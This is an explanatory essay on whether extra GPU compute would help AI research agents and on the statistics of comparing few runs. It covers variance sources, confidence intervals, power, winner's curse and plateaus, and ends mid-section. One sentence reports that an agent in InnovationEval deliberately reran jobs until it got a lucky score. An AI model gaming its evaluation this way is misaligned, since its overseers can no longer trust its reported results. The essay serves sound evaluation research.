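# Whether more GPU compute would improve the results of AI research agents, and how to read differences between runs

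## What research agents do with GPUs, and what "more compute" can mean

A research agent is a language model that plans, codes, launches and interprets machine-learning experiments without human help. The experiments train or test other models, usually much smaller ones, and they run on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks. Evaluators give the agent a written task, some starting code and a fixed budget of GPU time, and they score what it hands in at the end. Budgets differ enormously. In PostTrainBench, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) allow ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, while Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each. (A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, so eight GPUs held for three hours make 24.)

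When an agent does badly on such a test, people tend to suspect that it had too little compute. Whether they are right depends on how the agent uses GPU time to get results and on which of several kinds of "more compute" they mean.

### The loop

The agent reads the task and the code, proposes a change, runs a training job to test it, reads the score, and picks the next change based on the result. It repeats this until the budget runs out or it decides to stop, then submits its best version.

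*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent chooses a recipe $r_t$, given a history $H_{t-1}$ of all earlier recipes, scores, failures and notes. Executing the recipe produces a trained model $M_t$, and an evaluation returns a score that estimates the model's real ability with some random error. The agent cannot calculate in advance which recipe will score well, so it can only try one and keep the change if the noisy score goes up. *Athanor* describes this as hill climbing on a black box. It is better than blind trial and error because the agent already knows a lot about machine learning and can reason about why a change helped.

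In an invented example, an agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small image classifier that starts at 60% accuracy. Each training job takes two hours, so the agent can run five.

1. The agent lowers the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model. Accuracy rises to 64%.
2. It tries a larger network, which learns too slowly to finish in two hours: 62%.
3. It returns to the 64% version and adds distorted copies of the training images: 63.8%.
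4. It swaps in a different training algorithm, and the job crashes near the end without a score.
5. It looks through the best version's mistakes, notices that many training images carry wrong labels, and throws those images out: 69%.

The best-so-far curve plots the best score reached against the time or compute spent. Here it starts at 60%, rises to 64% at hour two, stays there for eight hours and rises to 69% at the end. It can never fall, because a failed experiment doesn't change the best score, so it looks the same whether the agent spent the flat hours on near misses or on crashes. The flat stretch is a plateau, and the final jump is a late discovery. With a budget of eight hours, the evaluators would have recorded 64%.

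Five experiments is a fairly realistic number. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven research tasks on one graphics card, agents started an average of 4 to 20 training scripts per run within the time limit, depending on the agent and the task. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent that waits for each result before continuing gets through roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day when the tasks are heavy on compute.

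Some searches run much longer. In the Athanor campaign, four agents with eight GPUs each worked for 104 hours and ran 500 jobs to turn a raw language model into a general assistant. Their best score on a suite of six tasks rose from 16.1 to 66.9. It reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost around $8,000.

### Experiment compute and inference compute

Those dollars cover two kinds of compute. Experiment compute is the GPU time used by the training and evaluation jobs the agent launches. Inference compute is the computation behind the agent's reading, reasoning and writing, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. A budget in GPU-hours normally limits only experiment compute.

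Experiment compute costs far more than the agent's own inference, at least in the cases with published accounts. In *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose among nine optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training). The run used about $2 of tokens and held GPU time worth about $520 at cloud prices, though the GPUs were simulated and replayed recorded jobs. The Athanor campaign cost $1,074 for inference and about $10,800 for GPUs. Its agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs.

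Inference compute matters even though it costs little, because the agent uses it to decide what to try. A longer run usually adds both inference and training compute, since each further experiment gives the agent another log to read, another decision to make and more code to write. So if an agent does better in twenty hours than in ten, the improvement may come from the extra training jobs or from the extra thinking, and evaluators cannot tell which unless they hold one of them fixed. The main exception is a run with the same number of longer jobs. In Athanor an agent spends no tokens while it waits, so lengthening each job would add GPU-hours and almost no inference compute.

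### Four ways to add GPU time

Suppose the evaluators of the invented run quadruple its budget, from 10 GPU-hours to 40. They could do this in at least four ways.

They could give the agent more time, such as 40 hours on the same GPU. The agent could then run twenty experiments in sequence, choosing each with knowledge of all the earlier ones. The longer run would also show whether the agent was still improving when the shorter run ended. On *InnovatorBench*, a set of research tasks for agents, the agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance, so a ten-hour limit would have stopped them too early.

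They could give it four GPUs at once for the original ten hours. The agent again gets twenty experiments, but now in five rounds of four. The four jobs in a round start before any of them has returned a score, so none can build on another. This tests whether waiting was holding the agent back. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built their AIRA2 agent on the view that it often is. Eight workers have a GPU each, and a central program sends out a new experiment as soon as any worker is free. This gives about eight times as many experiments per hour and shortens days of search to hours. Parallel GPUs save calendar time, but for the same number of GPU-hours, an agent on one GPU should do at least as well, because it can run everything the parallel agent runs and also learn between jobs.

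More compute can also mean larger training jobs. The agent still runs five experiments, but each uses four times the computation, on a bigger network or more data. It tests the same number of ideas but learns whether they work at a larger scale, and some work only there. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each input. In his made-up numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. An agent that can run only small jobs would see the 1.1-fold gain, perhaps fail to distinguish it from noise, and move on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured efficiency gain in AI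 software. If that is right, an agent limited to small jobs would miss some of the most valuable discoveries it could make, however many jobs it ran.

Finally, the evaluators could start four independent runs of ten hours each and keep the best. This tests how much results vary between attempts. Suppose the agent notices the wrong labels in one run out of five. The probability that it notices them in at least one of four runs is then $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, although it has not become any better at research. *1GC-7RC* reports the average of five runs and the best of five separately.

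Repeated runs also help less when the missing idea is unusual, because copies of the same model tend to start with the same approach. All four Athanor agents built on the same public dataset within the first hour, and that dataset made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. Zhou and colleagues see the small number of different ideas the agents tried as the clearest limit on the campaign.

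Each of the four options uses 40 GPU-hours, but they could easily produce four different scores. A claim that more compute would not have helped is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of additional compute.

### Validation scores and test scores

During a run, the agent uses a validation score to guide its choices, measured on data it can evaluate against repeatedly. Evaluators judge the final submission by a test score on data they hold back, because an agent that tries many things and keeps the highest-scoring one is partly selecting for luck. *FML-bench* (2026), which gives its agents 100 optimization steps per run, has separate validation and test jobs and reports the final result on the test.

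The Athanor records show how much luck can affect a score. From the second day on, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. The first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of them, and by an average of 0.4 points across all 23. That is small compared with a gain of fifty points, but it matters when comparing the top scores. The best single evaluation in the campaign scored 66.9, above the 66.4 of the model vendor's own release, but the team's submission averaged only 66.1 over three evaluations. A later measurement that allowed longer answers put the submission at 67.3 and the release at 66.5, a difference within the margin of error. On a held-out suite that the agents did not know existed, the submission closed 97% of the gap between the raw model and the vendor's release, so most of the gain was real.

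Poor selection can also make an agent seem to need more compute when it doesn't. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing the final submission by test score, rather than by validation score, raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. In those extra runs, the agent had found a medal-winning solution, but selection by validation score led it to submit a different one. AIRA2 hides the labels from the agent and uses a single split of the data for everyone, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search, and 10% held back for the final choice. With this setup, its results kept improving with more compute, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, more than memorized data, had caused the decline that earlier work attributed to overfitting.

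### Why forecasters care

People who forecast AI progress want to know which input is scarce. If compute limits research agents, their results should improve as budgets grow. If ideas or judgment limit them, extra GPUs mostly run more of the same, and improvement has to wait for better models. In practice these inputs depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that good ideas and the GPUs to test them are each worth little without the other. One way to measure an agent's skill is the compute multiplier, which is the compute a reference researcher needs to reach a score divided by the compute the agent needs.

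Ryan Greenblatt offers a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a claim that Anthropic had made for one of its models:

$$\text{rate of research progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

In this formula, labour means how fast the researchers work, and compute means experiment compute. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.15, and quadrupling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.9. Quadrupling both multiplies it by exactly 4, because the exponents add up to one. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, so quadrupling compute alone could multiply the speed of progress by anything from 1.5 to 2.6. These are guesses about a whole company's research, not forecasts for one agent on one task.

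The form of the equation matters more than the exponents. In Greenblatt's version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, more labour always helps even with compute fixed, but by less and less. Other forms have a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses one that weights labour and compute equally, with a parameter $\rho$ for how easily one replaces the other. If compute is fixed and labour grows without limit, progress can speed up by a factor of at most $0.5^{1/\rho}$. That factor is 32 at $\rho = -0.2$, about 6 at $-0.4$ and 2 at $-1$. Because the weights are equal, the same ceiling applies to adding GPUs while labour stays fixed.

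Researchers inside AI companies have mostly pointed to compute. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading companies, in March 2024, to imagine thirty AI copies of every colleague, each thinking thirty times as fast, while compute grew only at its usual pace. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for GPUs. Their estimates put overall progress at somewhere between 2 and 20 times its normal speed, far below the 900-fold increase in thinking. (Greenblatt's formula, given a thirtyfold speed-up and no extra compute, returns about 6.5.)

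The researchers disagreed widely about how much faster experimental work could go on the same GPUs with better judgment. One expected better-designed experiments to speed it up by 10–15%, another by two to five times. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher warned that small experiments can mislead, since training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. These estimates are weak evidence because they describe an imagined future and come from five people in the interviewers' own networks, who are most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

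Newer evidence points the other way, but outsiders can check little of it. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure because a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy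 them more GPUs. After accounting for this effect, he puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half.

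## What two, three or five runs can show

Runs are so expensive that evaluators testing whether more compute helps often have only two to five per compute budget. Suppose the agent from the invented image-classifier example scores 64% with 10 GPU-hours and 69% with 40. The extra compute may have caused the five-point gain, but the agent might also have scored 69% on a second run with 10 GPU-hours. The comparison therefore means little until evaluators know how much scores vary between runs with the same setup.

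### Where the spread comes from

Some of the spread comes from the GPU. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes this effect on parallel hardware, where the order can change between executions.

Training magnifies these rounding errors. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times, varying only the low-level GPU arithmetic. Accuracy had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.23 when they varied only the random starting weights. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows produced about as much spread.

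The training seed fixes the deliberate random choices in a job, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.008 across seeds, whether the seeds changed the starting weights, the data order or both. Almost any small disturbance is enough to cause most of this variation, so the effects of different sources don't simply add up. Fixing the seed also removes little of the variation, because other disturbances remain. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) attributes 74–87% of the standard deviation in an image classifier's scores to GPU arithmetic alone.

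A finite test set also adds chance variation to scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates that fully trained image classifiers differ in real quality by a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Most of the spread in their scores comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Shorter training runs, which are more likely on a tight budget, may produce larger real differences.

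The agent's own choices also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Across ten identical runs, an agent's best and worst results differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not prevent this variation. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, both runs produced the same 93 tokens, then one set out to search for a piece of code and the other to "check the Django source code". One of them looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

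Averaging over 500 tasks cancels much of this luck, but a research agent working on a single task has no such averaging. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured one part of this luck by having research agents write many programs for the same written idea. The programs' accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. Of the programs that ran completely, 69–83% scored exactly the same on all three of their training seeds, so most of the spread came from how the agent had coded the idea. In a full run the agent also chooses the idea, which can add to the spread.

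Finally, extra compute may raise the score by ten points on one task and not at all on another, and repeating runs on a single task cannot show that difference.

### Repeating a job is not repeating a run

Evaluators sometimes retrain the agent's final recipe with ten new seeds and report a narrow error bar. That error bar is correct for the recipe, but it doesn't show what the agent would submit on another attempt, because all ten retrainings use the same choices the agent made. In the invented example, the agent reached 69% by noticing wrong labels. Even if it notices them in only one run out of five, ten retrainings on the cleaned data will all score close to 69%.

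Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate the two kinds of variance. They studied methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, notes or surrounding code. The variance of a reported score is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\tau$ is the spread in true quality between the products of independent runs, and $\sigma$ is the noise in evaluating one product. With $n$ independent runs and $m$ evaluations of each product, the variance of the average is

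$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

More evaluations of the same run shrink only the $\sigma$ term. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 3 points, a single run evaluated once has a standard error of 4.2 points. Evaluating it a thousand times reduces that to 3.0 points, and further evaluations can't bring it below 3. The thousand scores also can't be used to estimate the remaining error, because estimating $\tau$ requires more than one run. Zeng and colleagues measured values of $\tau$ from 0 to 12.3 points.

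An older version of this mistake is to tune a model's settings once and then repeat only the final training. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed that $k$ such repeats have a variance of

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where $V$ is the variance of one result and $\rho$ is the correlation that the shared settings create. At $\rho = 0.5$, a hundred repeats are worth about as much as two independent ones. This is close to what their experiments found: on the task where it worked best, repeating only the weight initialization was never better than about two full repeats that included the tuning. A research agent's run is itself a long tuning search, so the unit to repeat is the whole run.

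### How wide the intervals are

For $n$ whole runs with average $\bar{x}$ and sample standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval for the agent's true average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for $s$ being an estimate. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three and 2.78 for five. Dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the half-widths below. The last column gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation.

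| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | Plausible true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s |

Suppose the invented agent scores 64% and 69% in two runs with the same budget. The interval for its average is 35–98%, which is too wide to be useful. A third run at 64% narrows it to 58–73%, and two more at 65% and 63% narrow it to 62–68%. Five runs are therefore enough for a rough estimate of this agent's average.

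*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests agents on improving a small language model and reports averages over three training seeds. After Claude Code worked on the model, the average maths score fell from 65.3 to 58.7, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The interval of 45 to 73 includes the starting score, so three seeds do not establish a loss. The average coding score rose from 65.0 to 70.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7. That interval, 66 to 75, lies just above the starting score, so the three seeds do support a gain in coding.

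Three runs can have a small standard deviation by chance, as the last column of the table suggests. A leaderboard in *MARS* (2026) shows one agent making valid submissions on 77.3% of tasks, with a standard error of 0.0 across three runs. Those runs happened to give the same rate, but a fourth could easily give a different one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two budgets with 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, evaluators need about

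$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per budget, where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between whole runs. If extra compute raises the average by exactly one standard deviation, this comes to 15.7. Allowing for the fact that the standard deviation is an estimate raises the answer to 17 runs per budget, or 34 in total. For the invented agent that means 850 GPU-hours to compare budgets of 10 and 40. At the 3,000 GPU-hours of an InnovationEval run, 17 runs would take 51,000 GPU-hours.

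Smaller effects soon take too many runs to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates this number for reinforcement-learning experiments whose scores vary by 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

With five runs per budget, the chance of detecting a one-standard-deviation gain is about 29%, and it reaches 80% only when the gain is two standard deviations. If evaluators find no significant difference, they can conclude only that extra compute did not produce a very large gain. It could still have produced one large enough to matter.

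Published comparisons rarely account for variation between runs. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers. None came with a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the proposed method. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead that small takes about 5 runs per method on the most stable of their four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest. On the noisiest benchmark, choosing the best of four methods from a single run of each was correct 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

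Comparing only a few runs can also show a difference where none exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one identical configuration into two groups of five, and a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer got p = 0.031 from five seeds each of two algorithms that performed equally well. Some such errors are unavoidable at a 5% threshold, since about one in twenty comparisons will show a significant difference even when there is none.

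### When runs simply succeed or fail

Some results are yes or no: the agent finds the key idea, or it doesn't. If its true success rate is $p$, it fails in all of $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with $n$ failures, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If every run fails, the 95% upper limit on the agent's success rate is 78% after two runs, 63% after three and 45% after five. An agent that fails five out of five runs might therefore still succeed almost half the time in the long run. The limit drops below 10% only after 29 failures in a row.

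If an agent has a 20% chance of noticing late in a run that the labels are wrong, it will miss the problem in all five runs with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. The five scores would then all be close to 64%, and the t-interval would be narrow and wrong, because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution and this agent's results fall into two clusters.

Comparing success counts is just as hard. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model produced no valid result in three attempts at an image-classification task, then two in three attempts after special training. If the training had made no difference and two of the six attempts were going to succeed, the chance that both would fall in the later group is 1 in 5. For three successes against none, the chance is 1 in 20. With five runs each, the chance of five against none is 1 in 252.

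Evaluators should use exact calculations like these for small counts. The common normal approximation estimates the spread from the observed rate, so after three failures in three runs it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals and bootstrap intervals both perform poorly on small samples.

### Keeping the luckiest result

Within a run, the agent compares noisy scores and keeps the highest. The best of $k$ equivalent results lies on average $c_k$ standard deviations above their mean, where $c_k$ is 0.56 for two results, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. Summers and Dinneen measured a standard deviation of 0.26 points when every source of randomness varied. With that much noise, if an agent tried twenty changes that made no difference, the best would appear to gain almost half a point on average. An agent can also exploit the noise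 deliberately by rerunning a job until it gets a good score, as happened in InnovationEval.

Usually some changes do help, and the winner is then partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the lucky part. If the true effects of the candidates have standard deviation $s$ and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation $e$, the winner's score overstates its true quality by an average of

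$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,c_k$$

When $s$ and $e$ are both one point and there are twenty candidates, the winner appears to be 2.6 points better than the average candidate but is actually 1.3 points better.

The effect can be much larger when a test is small. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every version that two such methods produced on a coding benchmark. The methods' own scores showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the re-evaluated change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points, so the apparent progress was noise.

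Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds, and ignoring the score that made it win, corrects for luck in the original result. That luck does not carry over to the new runs, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds this into a research agent. The system first measures how much scores vary between seeds. It then reruns the top few configurations on seeds that the search never used, and counts an improvement only if it exceeds twice that variation.

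*AutoScientists* (2026) uses a rule that requires less compute, in which a gain above two standard deviations needs no second run. This is risky in a long search because, even if the score to beat is known exactly, a useless change has a 2.3% chance of passing, and at least one of twenty such changes will pass 37% of the time.

Confirmation runs can also be misleading. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all three finalists of an evolutionary search scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on fresh seeds, as expected from selection on noise. But all three finalists of a random search scored higher, which selection on noise would not explain. The new seeds may have differed in difficulty, so it is safer to rerun the baseline on them too. If the evaluators then pick a winner from the confirmation scores, they are selecting on noise again, though less severely.

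Fresh seeds remove the bias but leave ordinary noise. Hu and Tang found that checking the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions gave the right gain on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh seeds also confirm only the program, not the idea behind it. When Ning and colleagues tested the best-scoring programs on new data, the programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points in two setups. New programs written for the same ideas beat it by 0.10 and 0.35, although a few tasks account for much of that gap.

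### Best-of-k scores

Evaluators sometimes report the best of several runs on purpose. For tasks with a yes-or-no result, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ out of $m$ recorded runs succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

With one success in five runs, pass@3 is $1 - 4/10$, or 60%. Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

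These numbers are a fair measure if someone can recognize the successful attempt and use it. But they are misleading when the budgets being compared have different numbers of runs. The best of five runs beats the best of two by 0.6 standard deviations on average, even if the agents are identical, so a budget with more runs will look better for that reason alone.

A best-of-k curve can also rise when all the candidates are equally good. Zeng and colleagues took 100 candidate instructions for an agent and plotted the estimated success rate of the best one against the number of candidates, which rose from 49.2% with one candidate to 61.8% with 100. They then calculated the curve that 100 equally good candidates would have produced. It ended only about 3.4 points lower, so most of the rise was luck.

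### Comparisons on shared seeds

Two training recipes may both do well on a lucky seed and badly on an unlucky one. If evaluators run both on the same seeds and subtract, the shared luck cancels. For $n$ pairs, equal spreads $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the paired results, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

According to Sharma's *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), pairing runs by seed is equivalent to having $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many runs, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results. At $\rho = 0.9$, that is ten times as many, and the one-standard-deviation gain that required 17 runs per budget would need only about four pairs. In Sharma's test, an economic simulation with 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

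In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds, and the new method scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 higher on the same seeds.

Pairing works less well for whole agent runs. Two runs diverge within a few tokens, and after that their training jobs belong to different experiments, even if they use the same seeds. The correlation between the runs' results may then be close to zero, in which case pairing doesn't make the comparison more precise. A negative correlation would make it less precise than comparing independent runs. Evaluators can still give both runs the same task, starting code and data split.

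When extra compute means more hours, researchers can learn more by scoring one run at hour 10 and again at hour 40 than by comparing separate runs, because both scores share the luck of the first ten hours. They should compare held-out test scores, since the best-so-far curve can never fall. An agent that expects 40 hours may also plan differently from one that expects 10, so its score at hour 10 may be lower than a real ten-hour run would reach.

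### Several tasks

With several tasks and several runs of each, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by drawing repeatedly from the results they already have. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a layered version for agents that operate computers. For research tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw as many tasks as there are in the benchmark, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
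2. For each drawn task, draw its runs with replacement in the same way.
3. Average the scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

The comparison of two budgets keeps each task's runs at both budgets together in the first step and averages the differences between the budgets. This removes the effect of task difficulty and leaves the variation in how much each task gains from the larger budget.

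Resampling only the runs treats the tasks as fixed and can give a far narrower interval. Suppose a benchmark has seven tasks with three runs each. The gain from extra compute varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a single run's estimate of that gain has noise of 5 points. The standard error is then $\sqrt{100/7 + 25/21}$, or 3.9 points, but counting only the noise between runs would give 1.1. Ten times as many runs per task would lower the full standard error only to 3.8, so the money would be better spent on more tasks.

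Resampling only the tasks shows how sensitive the results are to the choice of tasks, not how much they vary across repeated runs. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) ran its commercial agents once each and warns that its intervals for them have this limitation. The bootstrap can also draw only on observed scores, so with two runs of a task it has just two to draw from and will usually understate the noise.

### When a few runs are enough

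Three runs can be enough to tell two methods apart when the gap between them is clearly larger than the spread within each. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two methods with three seeds each. Their averages differed by 0.042 to 0.050 on the main measure, and the worst result of one method beat the best result of the other by 0.033 to 0.044.

Knowing the size of the noise from earlier runs helps almost as much. The 95% half-width is then $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which for two runs is 1.4 standard deviations instead of 9.0. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point improvement on their benchmark takes only one run per agent, because they had already measured the standard deviation at 0.7 to 1.8 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares measuring the noise beforehand to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of a ruler. In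 that project, the variance between trainings was about twice what the usual error bar covered. The earlier measurements have to come from the same kind of run, though. Noise between repeated training jobs can't be used as an estimate of noise between whole runs, and noise measured at 10 GPU-hours may be different at 40.

A single run can also show that something is possible. If an agent finds the key idea once with 10 GPU-hours, and the result holds up on new seeds, 10 GPU-hours can be enough, even if agents rarely succeed with that budget.

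Transcripts can help explain a score. If the transcript shows that the agent misread the task and spent every hour on the wrong metric, more GPUs would probably have led to more work on that metric. If the agent had found a promising change and its last job was still improving when time ran out, more hours might well have helped. One transcript cannot show how often either would happen again, but evaluators can count specific behaviours across several, such as whether the agent runs a test after editing a file. In a preliminary analysis by Zeng and colleagues, one such check had 13 to 57 times less noise than the final pass or fail. These checks cannot replace the final result, because an agent that passes more of them does not necessarily solve more tasks.

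## What plateaus and late discoveries say about more compute

Even if an agent's best score stops rising long before the deadline, more compute might still have helped. In the invented image-classifier run, the best score stayed flat for eight of the ten hours and then rose by five points. How misleading a plateau is depends on how often searches plateau when they could still find improvements.

### Blind search

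Suppose an agent learns nothing from its experiments, so that each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores. Every attempt in a run is then equally likely to be the best. Half of such runs therefore reach their best score in the first half of the budget and plateau for the rest. One run in ten is flat for its last 90%.

The $n$th attempt has a $1/n$ probability of setting a new best, by the same symmetry argument, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) sets out. A run of 100 attempts sets 5.2 new bests on average, counting the first attempt, and a run of 1,000 sets only 7.5, so long stretches without improvement are normal in this kind of search.

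If evaluators extend the run from $n$ attempts to $kn$, the probability of a new best in the extension is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

The chance that a run will beat its current best result is 50% if it is extended to twice as many attempts in total, 75% for four times as many and 90% for ten times as many. The length of the current plateau doesn't affect this chance, because whether one attempt sets a record is independent of whether any other does, as *Records in a changing world* explains. A run whose best result came at attempt 3 of 100 is as likely to improve in the next 100 attempts as a run whose best came at attempt 99.

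The improvement may be small, though. If scores follow a bell curve, the best score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean after 100 attempts, 2.75 after 200 and 3.24 after 1,000. With a standard deviation of 2 points, going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the best score by about half a point on average, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by about a point and a half. Some of that gain may be measurement noise.

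Bigger gains are possible when a few ideas are far better than the rest. If the chance of gaining more than $x$ points over the baseline falls in proportion to $1/x^2$, then doubling the attempts raises the typical best gain by about 41%, however long the run already is. The timing of new bests is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the distribution of gains. Evaluators therefore can't use the length of a plateau to predict whether the next improvement would be worth half a point or ten.

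### Rare breakthroughs

Some discoveries, such as noticing that training images carry wrong labels, are better described as events that either happen or don't. A simple model gives them a constant rate of $\lambda$ per GPU-hour. The probability of no discovery in $H$ GPU-hours is then $e^{-\lambda H}$, and setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate, as it did for runs that all fail:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}$$

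If a run produces no discovery in ten GPU-hours, the discovery rate could still be as high as 0.3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of a discovery in the next ten GPU-hours. But the rate could also be zero, in which case no amount of compute would help.

Showing that a longer run is unlikely to help takes far more data than one run provides. To be 95% confident that 30 more GPU-hours have at most a 10% chance of producing a discovery, evaluators need about 850 GPU-hours without a discovery, which is 28 times the planned extension. They can combine hours from several runs if the discovery rate is the same in all of them.

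### How improvement is spread over FML-bench runs

Real agents learn from their results, so late improvements should be more common than in blind search. *FML-bench* provides data to check this. Six agents each worked on 18 machine-learning tasks three times, giving 324 runs of 100 steps each. A step is one execution of the task's validation command, which takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU. All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so they differed only in how they searched.

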